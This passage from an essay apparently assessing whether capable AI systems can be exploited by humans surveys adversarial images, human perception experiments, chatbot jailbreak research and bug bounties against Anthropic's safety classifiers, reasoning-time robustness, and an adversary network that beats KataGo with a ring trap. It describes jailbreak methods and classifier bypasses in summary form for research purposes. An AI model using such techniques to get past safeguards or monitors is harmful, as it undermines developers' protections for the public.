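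The formula also helped them choose a more efficient combination of network size and data. Their best network reached a robust accuracy of 73.71%, about three points above the previous best, and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Training it took over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. They estimated that approaching the ceiling would take about $10^{30}$, roughly a billion times as many, unless training methods improved.

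The researchers then tested whether people could do better than 90%. AutoAttack had made their best network mislabel 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three of the researchers labelled the altered versions of those images, as did GPT-4, a 2023 chatbot. The people labelled about 64% correctly on average, and GPT-4 44%. The people scored about 25 percentage points higher on the unaltered versions.

To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network had labelled correctly under attack. This gave an average of 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. But nobody tested the assumption, and if people got 3% of those images wrong, their score would fall to about 88%. The attack also targeted the network rather than people, so the score does not measure how well people would do against an attack designed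 to fool them.

Some of the altered images were "invalid", meaning the attack had changed them so much that the original label no longer fitted. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if two of the four labellers labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the labellers made the same mistake as the network, because the picture now seemed to show a different kind of object. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise.

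People can no longer clearly tell the correct label of an invalid image, so it is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. Counting it as the network's mistake makes the network look more exploitable than it is. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but leaves 1,902 altered images that it got wrong and that people could often recognise. The ceiling near 90% may therefore reflect the test more than the limits of what networks can learn, but most of the gap between this network and a perfect score comes from real errors.

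### Models that take images and text

Many current chatbots can answer questions about pictures. They usually rely on an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into numbers the language model can use. An attacker can target this encoder much as they would a classifier. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of protecting such systems. It found that large-scale adversarial training on images and text together, rather than the scale of training on images alone, mattered most for choosing a robust encoder.

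The same paper also describes training the encoder and language model together, instead of plugging a robust encoder into an existing system. Under strong attacks, this raised accuracy on questions about pictures by 11.7% on average and improved the captions. The resulting models also produced less toxic text when an attacker used altered images as jailbreaks.

Companies do not release the networks behind their commercial chatbots, so outsiders can't run the gradient-based parts of AutoAttack on them. The best available evidence on these chatbots comes from attacks computed on other models, such as the attacks of Zhang and colleagues. The success rates of these attacks are not comparable with robust accuracy on ImageNet, but they show that far greater general ability has not removed the weakness.

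Scale alone has so far made networks much harder to fool with patterns that people design in advance. But ordinary networks still have almost no resistance to changes computed from their own gradients. Developers have to train networks to resist those changes, which typically lowers accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images by eight or nine percentage points. Even then, the most robust ImageNet network on RobustBench loses about a fifth of its correct answers when pixel values can change by up to four steps out of 256. The trend is in the direction the efficiency assumption predicts, but it depends on what developers train for as well as on how capable the network is.

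## Whether it is humans who predict the error

Efficiency is relative to an observer, so when a classifier mistakes a panda for a gibbon, it matters who the observer is. An unaided person looking at the altered photograph knows that it shows a panda, but has no reason to expect the classifier to get it wrong. A person who has the network's weights (its internal numbers) and an optimiser, a program that searches for the most damaging change, can produce the error at will. The observer could also be a person using a pattern that someone else's optimiser has already found, such as a printed sticker.

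### What an unaided person can guess

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can tell how a network will misread a picture. They told participants about a machine that sometimes gave surprising answers and showed them pictures that had fooled real networks. In most of the eight experiments, they asked which answer the machine had given. In every experiment, at least 81% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

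That figure makes people look better at the task than they were. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that it gives full credit to a participant who agrees with the network on only two pictures out of 48. By the same method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with the network. They recalculated the results as the average share of pictures on which people and the network agreed:

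| Pictures | Options to choose from | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless patterns that a network labels as objects | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| The same patterns | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise in one corner | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer-drawn objects with an altered surface | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

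People did better than chance on all of these, but much of their success came from ruling out implausible labels. For example, a network labelled a pattern with a bright orange curve "volcano". When Dujmović and colleagues offered alternatives that also fitted the picture, such as "missile" and "table lamp", participants agreed with the network on average 28.5% of the time across ten such patterns, where chance was 25%. With randomly chosen alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. Dujmović and colleagues also made static-like pictures to fool two ImageNet networks, and participants did no better than chance on those.

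Zhou and Firestone conjectured that if an attack is visible and works on many networks of human-level accuracy, people will tend to think the picture looks like the networks' answer. Dujmović and colleagues tested people on 20 pictures that each fooled at least nine of ten networks. When the alternatives were plausible, participants chose the networks' label less often than chance. This is evidence against the conjecture, but it isn't decisive because some of the ten networks were much less accurate than humans.

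These experiments also gave participants a large hint. They knew the machine had given a surprising answer and only had to work out which one. In ordinary use, nobody says beforehand which pictures the classifier will get wrong, and a person who can't pick them out can't improve its answers. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon in the panda photograph, even with only two labels to choose from. Errors that people can't pick out are therefore no evidence that a classifier is inefficient relative to an unaided person.

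People may get better with practice. Participants became more accurate over the course of the television-static experiment, but it had only eight trials.

### Errors that people can foresee without an optimiser

Other mistakes are much easier to plan. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI wrote "iPod" on a piece of paper and stuck it to an apple, and CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, classified the apple as an iPod. Anyone who knows that a network gives too much weight to writing can repeat this with other objects and words, using only pen and paper. They know in advance that the network is likely to err and what it will answer, and they can see what the object really is, so the network is clearly not efficient relative to them.

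Unusual poses and colours can also mislead networks. Dujmović and colleagues cite attacks that only rotate an object or change a picture's colours. People see these changes and ignore them, so the network's different answer is not due to sharper eyesight. Someone who knows that a network has mostly seen upright buses can reasonably expect it to have trouble with a bus on its side, although they may not be able to predict which wrong label it will give. Another simple method is to move an object to an unfamiliar background, as Zimmerli and colleagues did.

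ImageNet-A shows that unaltered photographs can have the same effect. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gathered 7,500 photographs that the network ResNet50 had misclassified, all of ordinary things such as animals and household objects. Another standard network of the time, which was not used to select them, classified only about 2% of them correctly.

It is less clear that people *predicted* these errors. Hendrycks and colleagues found them by running ResNet50 on many photographs and keeping the failures. This method needs no gradients, but it does need the network's answers. A person who studied the collection could learn some warning signs, such as a background more typical of some other object. But the 2% figure does not measure how well that person would do on new photographs, because it leaves out the odd-looking ones that ResNet50 got right.

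Later networks do far better on ImageNet-A. CoCa, a large Google network from 2022, labelled about 90% of the photographs correctly. Some improvement was to be expected, since the researchers had picked photographs that were hard for one older network. Still, the improvement fits what Zimmerli and colleagues found with human-designed alterations. The mistakes that people can foresee by looking at a picture have become rarer as networks have improved, as a defender of the efficiency assumption would expect.

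### Patterns that a search has already found

Once an optimiser has produced a pattern, people can sometimes reuse it without further computing. Zhou and Firestone describe a small colourful sticker that, when placed next to a banana, makes networks label the banana "toaster". Another attack makes a network classify a daisy as a jaguar by changing about 2% of the pixels, near the edge of the picture. A third gives an object, such as an orange, a surface texture that makes a network classify it as a power drill when viewed from several angles, and the attack still works on a 3D-printed copy.

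A person with the sticker knows that the fruit is a banana and that the network will probably call it a "toaster". If the sticker works reliably, they can systematically predict the error. This counts as a human prediction even though a computer found the pattern, because the definition of efficiency does not depend on how the observer learned the rule. A taxi driver who read about match-day traffic in a computer-generated report can still correct the navigation program. The amateur who beat strong Go programs likewise used a strategy that a computer search had found.

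An observer's knowledge of the system limits how well they can predict the error. A sticker made for one network may fail on another, or on the same network after its developers retrain it. Anyone who claims that people can predict the error should therefore specify which networks the pattern works on and how often.

### A person with weights and an optimiser

An attacker who has the network's weights can use an optimiser to compute a new change for each picture. Predicting that the change will cause an error still depends on a person, because the optimiser needs a label to define the loss it raises, and somebody has to supply that label. For photographs, the label ultimately rests on human judgement. The program can establish that the network's answer has changed from "panda" to "gibbon", but not which answer is right.

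Researchers usually assume that a small enough change leaves the correct label unchanged. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) state this assumption explicitly in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, and they checked it by looking at the altered pictures with no time limit. Predicting a mistake therefore takes both a person to judge the correct label and an optimiser to find a change that fools the model.

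This division of labour also limits what the attack proves. Anyone with a copy of a system can predict its answer by running the copy first, but they can tell that the answer is wrong only if they know the truth. Someone with a copy of a superintelligence could learn in advance its estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, and still have no idea whether the estimate was too high. Adversarial pictures are effective evidence because people are very good at recognising what they show, such as a panda. It does not follow that an optimiser would help people find errors in answers they cannot check.

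Defenders of the efficiency assumption can object that a human using an optimiser no longer counts as a human observer. Arbital's claim about chess programs likewise rules out machine assistance. A person who finds a program's mistake by consulting a better program has only relayed what the better program found.

There are two good replies. People have computers, and anyone who tries to contain an AI or break into one will use them. Arbital's standard also includes all of humanity and its institutions, so it would be odd to leave out their software.

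The comparison with chess is also weaker than it looks. A helper program in chess is better at chess than the program whose mistakes it reveals, whereas a gradient search cannot recognise objects at all. The search gets its information from the network under attack, and only the person does better than that network on the altered picture.

The objection has some force when the tools are themselves highly capable. If the observer's equipment includes an AI as able as the agent in question, the agent's inefficiency relative to that observer is weak evidence about what people can predict. So a claim of efficiency should specify the observer's tools. A system could be efficient relative to unaided people but inefficient relative to a security team with access to its weights, and both facts would be useful. The second matters even when a company keeps the weights secret, because changes computed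 on a public model can transfer to other models, as they did in the attacks of Zhang and colleagues.

### Whether people can be fooled in the same way

If humans did not make such errors, that might suggest that general intelligence protects against them. Elsayed and colleagues tested whether they do in 2018 by showing people pictures altered to fool ten neural networks at once. They had added a layer to each network that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. The changes to pixel values were 32 steps out of 256, large enough to notice but too small to mislead someone with time to look.

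The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that cut short further processing. They chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". For comparison, the researchers also flipped the changes upside down before adding them to the same kinds of picture. Flipping kept the amount of distortion almost the same, but the changes then had almost no effect on networks.

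Most participants made more mistakes when the changes were the right way up than when they were upside down: 22 of 35 in the cat and dog sessions, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with broccoli and cabbage. In another test, participants had to choose between two labels that were both wrong. For example, they might have to answer "cat" or "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane that the researchers had altered so that networks would classify it as a dog. Participants chose the label the change was designed to produce more often than chance, so the changes did more than make the pictures harder to see.

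The effect was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a first experiment that appears to use the same data, in which errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down changes. The same kind of attack succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on two networks that were not used to produce it. People with no time limit were generally not fooled.

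Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps. Participants saw two altered versions of one picture side by side and chose which looked more like a given category, for example which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. About 390 people took part in each of the three main experiments.

Across all sizes of change, participants picked the version that networks found more cat-like on roughly 54% to 56% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. Even changes of two steps had a measurable effect. In the omelette type of experiment, people followed those changes on 52% of trials, while a network not used to compute them did so on 85.3%.

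This is evidence that people respond to some of the same faint cues as networks, but not that the cues fool them. When participants had to name what a single altered picture showed, they made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16 steps.

### Changes computed on robust networks

Changes computed on adversarially trained networks had much stronger effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* that changes with a Euclidean norm of 30 altered people's judgements. Spread evenly over a picture, a change of this size shifts each colour value by about 20 steps out of 256. The researchers recruited 119 people online, showed them altered photographs of animals for 200 milliseconds each, and asked them to choose among nine categories such as "dog", "frog" and "crab".

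With changes from a robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers chose a wrong animal beforehand, people reported it about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. For arbitrary pictures from the internet, the rate was 55%. Changes from an ordinary network hardly affected people, and mixing in part of a real photograph of the target animal did not work within the same limit either.

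Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. But Gaziv and colleagues did not test people who could study a picture for as long as they wanted, so the results do not show that careful observers make these mistakes.

Whether these are mistakes is also debatable, since the change may have turned a picture of a dog into a picture of a frog. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the judgement of people with unlimited time as the correct answer. But by that standard, people with unlimited time cannot be wrong, as a group, about what a picture shows. The researchers acknowledge that anyone trying to fool such people will need another source of correct labels.

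The correct label for an image could be the object that was in front of the camera. By that standard, Gaziv and colleagues did induce errors, since the camera had photographed a dog. But the same standard would also count people as wrong if they saw a frog after an artist had painted a convincing one over the photograph. People therefore look exempt from adversarial examples partly because their own judgement defines the correct label. Their judgement doesn't define the answer to other questions, such as whether a number is prime, so they aren't exempt there.

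### Attacks without access to the brain

The comparison between people and networks is uneven because nobody can compute gradients through a brain. An attacker can tailor a change to a network's own weights, but to fool people must rely on changes computed on other networks, which may not transfer. The human results are therefore lower bounds on how easily people can be fooled. Elsayed and colleagues leave open two explanations for why people with more time resist their attack. Feedback connections in the brain may correct the first impression, or people may be just as vulnerable to other changes that can't be found using networks without such connections.

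A fairer comparison uses transferred attacks on both sides, like the 52% and 85.3% that Veerabadran and colleagues report. People still resist the attacks much better, although the second network probably resembled the networks used in the attack more than a brain does. The gap was narrower when a robust network generated the changes. Gaziv and colleagues found that the change typically had to be about twice as strong to disrupt people as much as it disrupted a separately trained robust network. These results support the claim that people are more resistant than networks to the attacks tried so far. They can't show either that people have no adversarial examples or that small ones would work on a person who looks carefully.

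Better models of individual people could make the attacks stronger. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) made pictures on a network's boundary between two categories and used them to steer what particular people reported. Fitting the network to a group's answers raised its accuracy by about 4 percent, and fitting it to one person's raised it by about 2 percent. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) attacked networks that predict activity in the brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. It notes that the effect of such changes on the brain areas themselves is unknown. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons generally found systematic differences between people and models, with and without time limits.

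The human experiments also show that a weak tool can help predict the responses of a much more capable mind, at least when that mind has only a fraction of a second to look and no chance to check its answer. The robust network that Gaziv and colleagues used was a version of ResNet50, which took about eight days to train on four graphics processors and can only classify pictures. It is far less capable than a person, yet with its help the researchers could choose in advance what people would report seeing, and they were right more often than not.

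## Handcrafted jailbreaks of chatbots

People can often jailbreak a chatbot without an optimiser or access to its weights. They write a message, read the reply and try again. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini compared jailbroken chatbots to fooled image classifiers. Both kinds of model do well on ordinary inputs and badly in the worst case.

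A jailbreak that works reliably is an exploit, because its user knows in advance that the chatbot will comply. It is less obvious that complying is an error. Instrumental efficiency depends on the agent's own preferences, so a chatbot that gives forbidden help makes an error only if refusing would have served those preferences better:

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{refuse}]>\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{comply}].$$

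Here $U$ measures what the chatbot prefers, which may differ from what its developers prefer. A successful jailbreak is clearly a loss for the developers, but it is a loss for the chatbot only if the chatbot "wants" to refuse.

### Three readings of a jailbreak

Suppose a pharmacy trains an assistant not to sell a certain medicine without a prescription, and a customer talks the assistant into selling it anyway.

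The assistant may want to follow the rule but fall for a forged prescription. On this "mistake" reading, the sale is an error by the assistant's own standard. If chatbots are like this assistant, jailbreaks are direct evidence that chatbots are not instrumentally efficient.

The assistant may instead have learned a rule the pharmacy didn't mean to teach, such as refusing anyone who looks nervous. Selling to a calm customer follows that rule. On this "training gap" reading, a jailbreak shows that the developers failed to produce the preferences they intended. That matters a great deal for safety, but it isn't evidence of inefficiency, because an efficient agent with the same preferences would also comply.

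A chatbot with no settled attitude to the rule might just do whatever the last person suggested. On this "no preference" reading, there is no $U$ to put into the formula, so the chatbot is neither instrumentally efficient nor inefficient. We can then learn little from its failures about a future agent with stable goals.

Some jailbreaks may also involve an error of estimate, such as mistaking a harmful request for a harmless one. If people can cause this error at will, the chatbot is not epistemically efficient relative to them, whatever its preferences. The same applies to the separate classifiers that some companies use to block harmful exchanges with a chatbot. Their only task is to tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones, so missing a harmful one is an error in the same sense as labelling a panda "gibbon".

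The best-known explanation of jailbreaks fits the training-gap reading most naturally. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes in *Jailbroken*. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. The second is mismatched generalisation. A chatbot learns its general abilities from far more varied text than its safety training covers, so it can understand some requests that it never learned to refuse.

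The researchers built attacks based on each principle and tried them on the leading chatbots of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 from the developers' own safety testing. When the researchers altered an attack so that it no longer put the two aims in conflict, GPT-4 went back to refusing. They counted any reply on the forbidden topic as a success, without checking whether it was accurate.

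Wei and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from adversarial examples because jailbreaks "elicit unsafe capabilities rather than cause model errors". This is reasonable if the chatbot is doing what its training rewarded. But a chatbot with competing objectives may not have a single set of preferences if it settles the conflict differently each time someone rewords a request.

Researchers still use both hypotheses. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for mismatched generalisation, from attacks that went beyond the patterns covered in safety training. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the reasons safeguards fail "insufficiently understood".

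### Evidence that could separate the readings

One test would be to show a chatbot the whole exchange afterwards and ask whether it should have helped. If helping was a mistake, the chatbot should consistently say no, and should refuse the next time if it can remember the attack. If the attack exploited a gap in its training, it might stand by its answer. If its judgment changed with the wording of the question, that would suggest it had no preference. The test is weak on its own because developers also train chatbots to disapprove of harmful answers, so a chatbot could condemn the exchange without having had any preference against it at the time. A chatbot that gave up another goal to avoid helping would be stronger evidence of such a preference.

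Researchers can also detect jailbreaks from a model's activations, the numbers it produces internally as it reads and writes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to detect harmful exchanges from a weighted sum of Claude Sonnet 4's activations. They tested it on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best version let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, almost matching a separate classifier built from a small language model.

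The model's activations therefore usually contained enough information to tell that an exchange was harmful. This makes it less likely that most jailbreaks work by hiding what the user wants, as a forged prescription hides what a customer wants. The model may be more like a shop assistant who can tell that the prescription is forged but sells the medicine anyway, because he doesn't care enough about the rule.

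But a model can contain information that doesn't affect what it does. The probe also learned what counts as harmful from another classifier's labels, so it does not show that the model itself distinguishes harmful from harmless in the same way. And the exchanges were recorded beforehand, so nobody was trying to evade the probe.

The three readings also imply different effects from giving a chatbot longer to think. If jailbreaks are mistakes, the chatbot should catch more of them. If they come from a training gap, the extra time should help only where training gave the chatbot a reason to refuse. If the chatbot has no stable preferences, the extra time should bring no steady improvement.

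### How long experts need

Companies and governments hire people to attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. The attackers mostly look for universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests within a subject. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information that was nearly as accurate as answers from a similar model without safeguards.

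The attacks had become much harder to find for some systems. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. The later one took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. That difference is too large to dismiss, although two systems are not enough to establish a trend.

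Xander Davies, who works on the institute's tests, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

The institute ran a public competition with the company Gray Swan AI in which people attacked many models, and compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores tended to resist a little better, but the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance ($R^2=0.097$). Davies recalls that some people expected smarter models to understand an attacker's intentions well enough to resist, but attributes most of the recent gains in resistance to companies' investment in particular defences,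 such as extra training and separate classifiers.

This suggests that chatbots, like image classifiers, do not become resistant through general ability alone. It also supports Wei and colleagues' 2023 argument that larger models alone would not solve the problem. They called for safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the models they protect. The UK AI Security Institute likewise warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack if it understands messages that a weaker monitoring model does not.

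Results from 2026 are similarly uneven. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reported testing four leading models under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

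If an expert spends seven hours finding an attack and then publishes it, a casual user who would never have found it could repeat it in minutes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has drafted a rating scale that scores both how easy a jailbreak is to discover and how easy it is to deploy, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

### Bounties on Anthropic's classifiers

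Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on how much effort a jailbreak takes. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers, one for the user's messages and one for the chatbot's replies. They trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. 183 of them took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to obtain answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

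Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-written attacks worked on an unprotected Claude, compared with 4.4% when the new classifiers were in place. Anthropic then opened a protected version of Claude to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

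The demonstration was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a real deployment it could fix weaknesses as it found them.

Cunningham and colleagues continued the bounties on four versions of the defence. They counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it answered more than five of eight forbidden questions at half the detail of an unprotected model or better:

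| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on messages and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None |
| Probe, then classifier (production version) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

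Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version, and the one high-risk flaw took 30 hours to find. This version flagged only 0.05% of requests in a trial on ordinary traffic, so its resistance did not come from refusing everything.

The figures are encouraging, but the evidence for the last improvement is weak. If the production version were as vulnerable as the first version in the table, testers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk flaws in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The versions also protected different models, and the later bounties used different questions and rewards.

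Whether a cell in such a table is empty also depends on who was looking for jailbreaks. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, although they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. The production version may have similar flaws that the bounty's participants missed.

A jailbreak that gets past the defence can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on the hardest part of GPQA with two earlier jailbreaks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% in normal use to 49% with one jailbreak and 32.3% with the other. They still considered the attacks worrying, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's abilities less.

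### The system cards of autumn 2026

A blocked request is poor evidence of what a model prefers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, explains that the two are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. If Fable blocks a request that Mythos would answer, the difference comes from the safeguards around the model.

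OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more direct evidence about a model itself, because OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the classifiers that protect the public version. Astra resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks that sought help with hacking, while Sol refused 59%.

Such comparisons can make the newer model look more robust than it is. OpenAI notes that it made the attacks in the system card's fixed tests specifically to jailbreak earlier models, so it expected those models to do worse. Half of the attacks came from an attacking program that supplied none of Astra's training examples, so Astra is less likely to have merely learned to recognise one program's style.

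A model with a high average refusal rate can still do badly in the worst case. If a model had a 91.5% chance of refusing each of ten independent attempts, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from each reply and a model may resist every version of an attack. OpenAI therefore ran another test in which an attacking program adjusted its approach over several messages, and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test.

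Even a test with an adaptive program may miss attacks that people would find. In October 2025, researchers reported that human red-teamers had defeated defences that had passed automated tests. Carlini argues in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that chatbot defences are harder to evaluate than those of image classifiers. He said he could check an image defence in two days by following its gradients, but knew of nobody who could do the same for a chatbot. A formula for whether a reply is harmful is hard to write, and text changes one word at a time instead of by tiny amounts. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a chatbot than for an image classifier, unless many skilled people have also tried to break the chatbot.

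### Longer reasoning

Many recent chatbots reason in writing before they answer. This gives them a chance to reconsider, which GoogLeNet, the network in the panda example, lacked. If reflection removed exploits, longer reasoning should make jailbreaks fail.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, spend more computation on reasoning. They didn't tell the models what kind of attack to expect or train them on attacks for the tasks being tested. More reasoning improved resistance to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as the amount of reasoning grew.

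Zaremba and colleagues found important exceptions, where more reasoning did not make the models more reliable. They also explored attacks aimed specifically at reasoning models. Like robust accuracy, a near-zero attack success rate applies only to the attacks tried.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the components of an attack resemble the model's training data. In experiments with models that take both images and text, simple ways of using more computation greatly increased resistance to attacks, but only in models that were already fairly robust. Even brief training on adversarial examples should therefore make extra reasoning a more effective defense.

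The steady gains that Zaremba and colleagues found are evidence against the no-preference reading, at least for the tasks they tested. A chatbot that merely did what the last message suggested would not be expected to resist better after more thought. Some successful attacks therefore look like mistakes that the chatbot can correct with more time. The dependence on earlier training supports the training-gap reading for many of the other successful attacks, since reasoning cannot make a chatbot act on a preference it never acquired.

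The same pattern limits how much reflection can contribute to efficiency. The bias-correction argument works only if the agent foresees every error in its answers that people can foresee. A chatbot that reasons for longer catches more of its errors, but it can correct only what it recognises as an error, and an attacker can look for requests that still seem acceptable to it after long deliberation.

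## Go programs beaten by amateurs

A Go program looks ahead before it acts and has a clear goal, so a loss is plainly a failure. Classifiers don't look ahead or have goals, and nobody is sure whether refusing forbidden requests is a goal for a chatbot. The best Go programs are also far stronger than any human player, so they are the closest tested case to a superhuman agent.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

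KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, has a neural network that takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of KataGo's chance of winning. A tree search uses both to explore possible continuations. Each "visit" adds one position to the search, so KataGo gets stronger with more visits per move. The network learned by playing against itself.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked the strongest KataGo network at the time. They estimate that the network plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman beyond 128 visits per move. With 512 visits, its estimated rating is over 600 points above that of the best human, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games against that player.

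### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a second, much smaller network, the adversary, only to beat KataGo:

1. Start the adversary with random internal numbers.
2. Have it play a frozen copy of KataGo, and train it only on its own moves.
3. When it looks ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. (The researchers could run this network on any position but did not use its weights.)
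4. Once the adversary wins often enough, switch to a stronger version of KataGo or give KataGo more visits.

The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early when KataGo played without search. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game while it was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. Some people objected that human players would have considered KataGo the winner, because they remove doomed stones before counting. Wang and colleagues replied that they had used rules KataGo was trained on and had switched off its options for human-style play.

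They then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary. This one used 14.0% as much computation as KataGo's training and less than 2% as many games. It also beat KataGo without the ban on early passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

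The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large to be chance. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The adversary also played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked at about the level of a novice.

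Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

### The ring trap

The adversary begins by placing a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group, forming a ring. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures all of it. In a game that an expert on the team analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring with one simple move at any time before move 189. Wang and colleagues think even someone who had played for only a few months might have found it.

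For most of such a game, KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. KataGo fails to predict this change in its own estimate, even though it checks its judgement by looking ahead. According to the bias-correction argument, such a failure should be impossible.

Looking further ahead helps. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had made a move that turned a win into a loss. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary had also learned to set deeper traps for opponents that search more. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

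### Winning without a computer

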